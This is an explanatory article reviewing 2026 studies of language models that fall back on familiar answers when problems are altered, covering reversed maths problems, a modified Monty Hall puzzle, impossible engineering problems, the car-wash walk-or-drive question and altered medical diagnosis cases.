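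### From −1 back to 20

A model can work out the correct answer and still give the familiar one as its final answer. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses existing problems. It hides one of the numbers, states the original answer, and asks for the hidden number. In an invented example, "Ann has 5 apples and buys 3. How many does she have?" becomes "Ann buys 3 apples and now has 8. How many did she have before?"

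In one example, the correct answer was 20 for the original problem and −1 for the changed one. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, gave the equation "100-|-1|=20" and answered 20.

The objection is reasonable, and stopping there to question the problem would have been useful. But 100 − |−1| is 99, so the last step does not follow even from the model's own reasoning. The 20 most likely comes from the original problem, which Zhao and colleagues suggest the model had memorized.

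When 20 open models were tested on reversed versions of six sets of problems, they rarely gave the original problem's answer. Between 0.2 and 2.9 percent of their answers matched it. Even among the problems that a model solved in the original form and failed in the reversed one, at most 3.7 percent of the answers matched in any set or language. Some matches must be coincidences, particularly in school arithmetic, where many answers are small whole numbers.

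There may have been so few because the problems were reversed. The original answer now appears in the problem as a given fact, so repeating it as the solution would be an obvious mistake. The share rose to 5.7 percent in a cruder version that kept the original question and added the new one after it, but a model that answers the first of two questions is not necessarily recalling anything. The RoR-Bench problems, by contrast, ask the original question in nearly the original words.

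Zhao and colleagues also trained four small models on 1,000 school problems together with the reversed versions, and compared them with models trained on two copies of the same 1,000 problems. The models trained with reversed problems did better in 17 of 24 comparisons. The comparisons measured general accuracy in mathematics, so they don't show whether the training made models less likely to repeat a remembered answer.

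### A Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found that newer models can still fail on a reversed version of a classic problem. They tested eight pairs of models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without extended reasoning.

In their version of the Monty Hall problem, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal for its return, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep and not the car. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. The sheep he reveals is the ordinary one. Should the contestant switch?

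| First door hides | Games out of 300 | Games in which the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Winning choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 100 | 100 | Stay |
| Ordinary sheep | 100 | 0 | – |
| Car | 100 | 50 | Switch |

The contestant knows this is one of the 150 games in which the ordinary sheep appears. Staying wins 100 of them, or 2/3, so the contestant should stay. In the classic problem, switching wins 2/3 of the time.

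Avena and colleagues report that several models answered "switch", but don't say how many. The calculation is tricky and there were only three possible answers, so some of those models may have made a mistake in probability unrelated to the classic problem.

Their other results show that familiarity can help. Models were almost perfect on most well-known paradoxes in the usual wording, but accuracy dropped by more than 20 percent on average when the researchers kept the mathematics and changed the story. Changing the story had raised scores on Unpuzzles, but here the classic answer was still correct, so hiding the resemblance removed a useful clue. On the full set of 20 counterintuitive problems, models generally did better with extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best, at 84 percent.

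### Noticing a contradiction and acting on it

You can't tell from a final answer whether a model noticed that anything was wrong. o1 never mentions drifting in its working for the boat problem, but the model that answered 20 had already found −1. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured whether models noticed the problem separately from what they finally answered, using models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

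Each of the 30 main pairs of mechanics problems has a sound version and a version in which one changed value makes the situation impossible. The flawed problems are not edits of famous ones, so a model could fail on them without recalling a known problem. Models had to end every reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed.

One problem describes a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The other values imply that the beam's left end rises by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version, a gauge shows it moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then ignored the gauge, solved the rest and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its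 calculation on the reading.

Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 combined replies. In all 12, the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it then answered a corrected version of the problem. AI raters labeled the replies and no human validated the labels, but numerical checks also showed that those 11 answers fit a corrected problem.

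Whether such a reply counts as a failure depends on whether a person or a program reads it. An engineer who reads the explanation learns about the faulty gauge, but that information is lost if a program reads only the status. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured part that a program would use.

Older models more often missed the flaw. Sonnet 5 rejected only 3 of the 30 flawed problems, and in 14 cases it ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Models that solved more of the sound problems did not always reject more of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 sound problems and rejected 7 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

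Models sometimes answer impossible questions that have no famous original. Their low scores on the impossible problems in RoR-Bench may therefore come partly from a general habit of supplying a solution, and not only from memory of the original problems.

The wording of the options affected this tendency. Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four solved fewer of the sound ones.

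## Everyday and clinical questions that resemble common ones

Researchers and puzzle collectors wrote most of the problems described so far to catch models out. In February 2026, a Mastodon user got a similar result by asking ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash their car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

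The task is to get a car washed, but it resembles the familiar task of choosing how to make a short trip, for which walking is usually sensible. With only two options, an answer of "walk" is weak evidence that a model substituted the familiar task, so the reasons it gives matter more than its choice.

### Naming the task before answering

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with the distance set at 100 meters. The model answered 20 times under each of six system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message).

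| System prompt | Answers that recommended driving, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 |
| Adviser, told to state the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| Adviser, with both the facts and the four steps | 19 |
| All of these, with background on why the car needs washing | 20 |

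Asking for the four steps raised the share of correct answers from 0 to 85 percent. Telling the model the car's location helped much less, so missing information was not the main problem. The differences between 17, 19 and 20 correct answers out of 20 could easily be due to chance, although Jo credits the last two additions with gains of 10 and 5 percentage points.

Jo attributes the improvement to the step where the model names the task. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it described the task as getting the person there. This pattern fits Jo's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a common cause could have produced both the car-related description and the correct recommendation.

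By Jo's rough count, about 70 percent of the wrong answers cited only the distance, for example that 100 meters takes a minute or two on foot. Another 20 percent added advantages such as saving fuel. These reasons would suit any short trip, so they are better evidence of substitution than the answer "walk" alone. The other 10 percent mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

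When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, Sonnet 4.5 corrected 19 of its 20 wrong answers to the bare question. That follow-up is a strong hint, but the model could clearly use the requirement once someone pointed it out. The study is a single-author pilot with one question and one model, so it can't show how often everyday requests go wrong or whether the four steps help with other questions.

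### The same steps inside a longer prompt

Jo's interest in the question came from InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews and whose system prompt included the four steps. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the steps on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the ten-line prompt from the earlier study, the model recommended driving in all 20 runs, and then in all 100 runs of a larger check. With the same steps inside InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

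Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In one informal trial, the model first answered "Walk", then went through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

The main runs offer only partial support. Of the 34 answers under the long prompt that did not recommend driving, 5 mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. In the other 29, the model's reasoning apparently never reached that point. Answering "walk" first might have steered the later reasoning away from the car, but Jo didn't test the order of answer and reasoning separately from the rest of the prompt. The long prompt also told the model to answer as a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. One of its rules was to "ALWAYS answer the ACTUAL question asked", which evidently didn't prevent the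 mistake.

Jo also never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without instructions. The perfect score could therefore come from the four steps, from improvements in the model, or from both.

### A common question or a conspicuous number

In these failures, the model may be answering the common question about short trips and giving too little weight to the words "wash my car", as with "Monday" in the cowboy riddle. It may instead be giving too much weight to the distance, which the prompt states, and missing a requirement that the prompt leaves unstated.

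If the resemblance to a common question causes the mistake, models should have little trouble with requests that don't resemble one. But if the stated number causes it, they should also fail on unusual requests that contain figures to compare and leave a requirement unstated.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) favors the explanation that the stated number misleads the model, and calls the problem *salience bias*. The car wash is only the opening example. The paper's test, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as transporting water with a slotted spoon. The requests also include distracting details like prices and times. A correct answer points out that the request is impossible and doesn't supply a plan. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 55 percent, and eight scored below 30 percent. The researchers selected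 requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures aren't estimates of how often models fail in everyday use.

Models failed more often on requests with more numbers, which fits the salience explanation. However, the researchers compared different requests instead of adding numbers to the same one, so the requests with more numbers may have been harder for other reasons.

Models often noticed the problem and made the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this for 44 percent of the requests, and noticed the problem and declined for 27 percent. Wu, Xue and colleagues took answers in which four models had noticed the problem but gone ahead, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90 percent of the new answers were correct, so the researchers conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. But the models had already shown that knowledge in these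 cases by mentioning the problem. The experiment leaves out the answers that never mentioned it, where the models may have lacked the knowledge.

SaliTrap shows that models overlook unstated requirements in requests that aren't variations on a famous question. It is less informative about the car wash question, where one of the two options works and the model only has to choose it.

### Moving the car wash farther away

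A more direct test is to change only the distance in the question. A model that applies the requirement should recommend driving at every distance, while one that answers the common question should give the same answer for the car wash as for a coffee shop equally far away.

Li and colleagues ran this test on seven open models, using 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer. At 100 meters, six of the seven models favored walking, with typical odds from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1, depending on the model. These six switched to driving at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers, although the distance should make no difference.

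However, the models did distinguish the car wash from the coffee shop. At any given distance, the odds of walking were lower for the car wash, by a factor that stayed roughly constant within each model but ranged from about 7 to about 24,000 between models. In the odds formula, the purpose of the trip worked like evidence of a fixed strength, which a short distance could outweigh. But the purpose should rule out walking at any distance, because the car has to be there to be washed.

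The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its answers also depended on the distance. It favored walking only slightly even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a small shift was enough to make it recommend driving.

The models could not write out their reasoning, and some might have caught the mistake if they had been able to. The constant factor may also overstate how much the requirement affected the answer, since mentioning a car could itself make "drive" more likely.

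These results make complete substitution unlikely in the seven models, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations. A habit of recommending walking for short trips would make the answer depend on distance, and so would giving too much weight to "100 meters". Li and colleagues also masked or replaced the distance, and every model moved towards driving. Changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects. These findings fit the salience explanation, but a question without a short distance also looks less like the common question about short trips.

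Two other changes would separate the explanations better.

| Change to the car-wash question | Expected if the model answers the common question | Expected if the stated number counts for too much |
|---|---|---|
| Say "next door" instead of "100 meters away" | It still recommends walking | It recommends driving more often |
| Keep "100 meters away", but ask what to take along | It usually mentions the car | It often leaves out the car |

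The predictions are not airtight, since "next door" is a conspicuous phrase too. The comparison would need many errands and several wordings of each.

### When the car can stay at home

A model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right without considering why the car is needed. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card can catch this, because the car can stay at home. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday questions like these. Both questions in a pair offer the same two options, but changing a few words removes the unstated requirement. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

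They tested ten models on these pairs. The table shows how often five of the models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the option the requirement calls for.

| | Requirement applies (%) | Requirement removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 10 |

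The ideal score is 100 percent in the left column and 0 in the right. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

All ten models more often applied a requirement that wasn't there than missed one that was. They may be biased toward the cautious option. Some of these errors could also be substitution in the opposite direction. People who go to a car wash nearly always take the car, so a model might treat a trip to buy a gift card there like an ordinary wash. Models trained after February 2026 could also have learned "drive" as the answer to the viral question, which would make the car-wash question itself a familiar task.

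The models still make the original mistake. When something had to be at the destination, as the car does, they chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

The pairs also cast doubt on some remedies. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models. One instruction, to break the goal into the steps or resources it needs, is close to Jo's task step. It was the only one that clearly helped a model tell the two versions apart, and it did so only on DeepSeek R1, by a small amount. Jo used only a question to which "drive" is the right answer, so the four steps may partly have worked by making the model recommend driving more often. Wu, Xue and colleagues also report that a prompt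 to check feasibility raised scores on SaliTrap, but every request there is impossible, so the scores would not fall if a model became too suspicious of ordinary requests.

Models that grade answers can make the same mistake. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what the hidden requirement was and had it grade answers to questions without that requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. It made no errors when they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response.

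### Diagnoses that follow the original case

In medicine, a single finding can change the diagnosis while most of the patient's story stays the same. In an invented example, chest discomfort that comes on after meals and when lying down suggests acid reflux. If it comes on with exertion and eases with rest, it suggests angina. A model that still answers "reflux" in the second case may be following the rest of the description and giving too little weight to the detail that changed.

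In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started from patient records in DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis, and used a language model to turn each record into a first-person account. They then replaced the findings that distinguished the correct diagnosis from its closest competitor with findings that pointed to the competitor. They kept a pair only if at least two of three judge models rated the new case as supporting the new diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found that 96 percent met all their criteria.

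The main measure is how often a model gave the same diagnosis for the altered case, among pairs where it diagnosed the original correctly. The last three columns below come from the published rates and show how each model handled the altered cases in those pairs.

| Model | Original diagnosed correctly (%) | Altered: correct (%) | Altered: original diagnosis (%) | Altered: something else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
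| GPT-5 | 54 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 29 | 43 | 28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 29 | 43 | 27 |

All five models gave the original diagnosis more often than the correct new one. Random guessing among 49 diseases would seldom produce this pattern. In more than 35 percent of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning did not mention the key symptoms. In the rest, it mentioned them but analyzed them too little or explained them away.

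This is still weaker evidence of substitution than a memorized riddle answer. The researchers chose records in which the two diagnoses were almost equally probable, so the original diagnosis was not clearly the more familiar one. The altered case also keeps most of the original's symptoms, some of which may support the old diagnosis. The models did poorly even on the unaltered cases. A model that can't tell two similar diseases apart and always names the same one would look as if it were returning to the original. Asking a model directly which disease the changed finding supports would show whether it had the knowledge but failed to use it.

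Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models have stronger expectations and are therefore more likely to miss contrary evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this claim, but the Qwen3 models don't. The version with 14 billion weights returned to the original diagnosis 54 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the versions with 32 and 235 billion weights. GPT-5 also solved both cases in more pairs than any other model that worked alone.

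Their remedy makes a model check its evidence in stages. The system lists possible diagnoses, summarizes the patient's findings separately, looks up evidence that would distinguish the candidates, and penalizes a diagnosis when findings it should produce are missing. With Qwen3-32B, this reduced how often the model returned to the original diagnosis from 43 to 38 percent and raised the share of pairs with both diagnoses correct from 12 to 20 percent. Adding lessons from training cases brought these figures to 34 and 24 percent. Those cases came from the same dataset and covered the same diseases, so the added gain might be smaller elsewhere.

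*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models have a related weakness on medical questions that depart from textbook patterns. The paper connects this weakness to McCoy and colleagues' argument that next-word prediction favors probable text.

The MedEinst results don't show how often models would misdiagnose patients in practice. The models worked from a single written account, whereas a doctor could ask the patient more questions or order a test. No doctors diagnosed the same cases under the same conditions, so the results also don't show whether doctors would be less likely than the models to stay with the original diagnosis.
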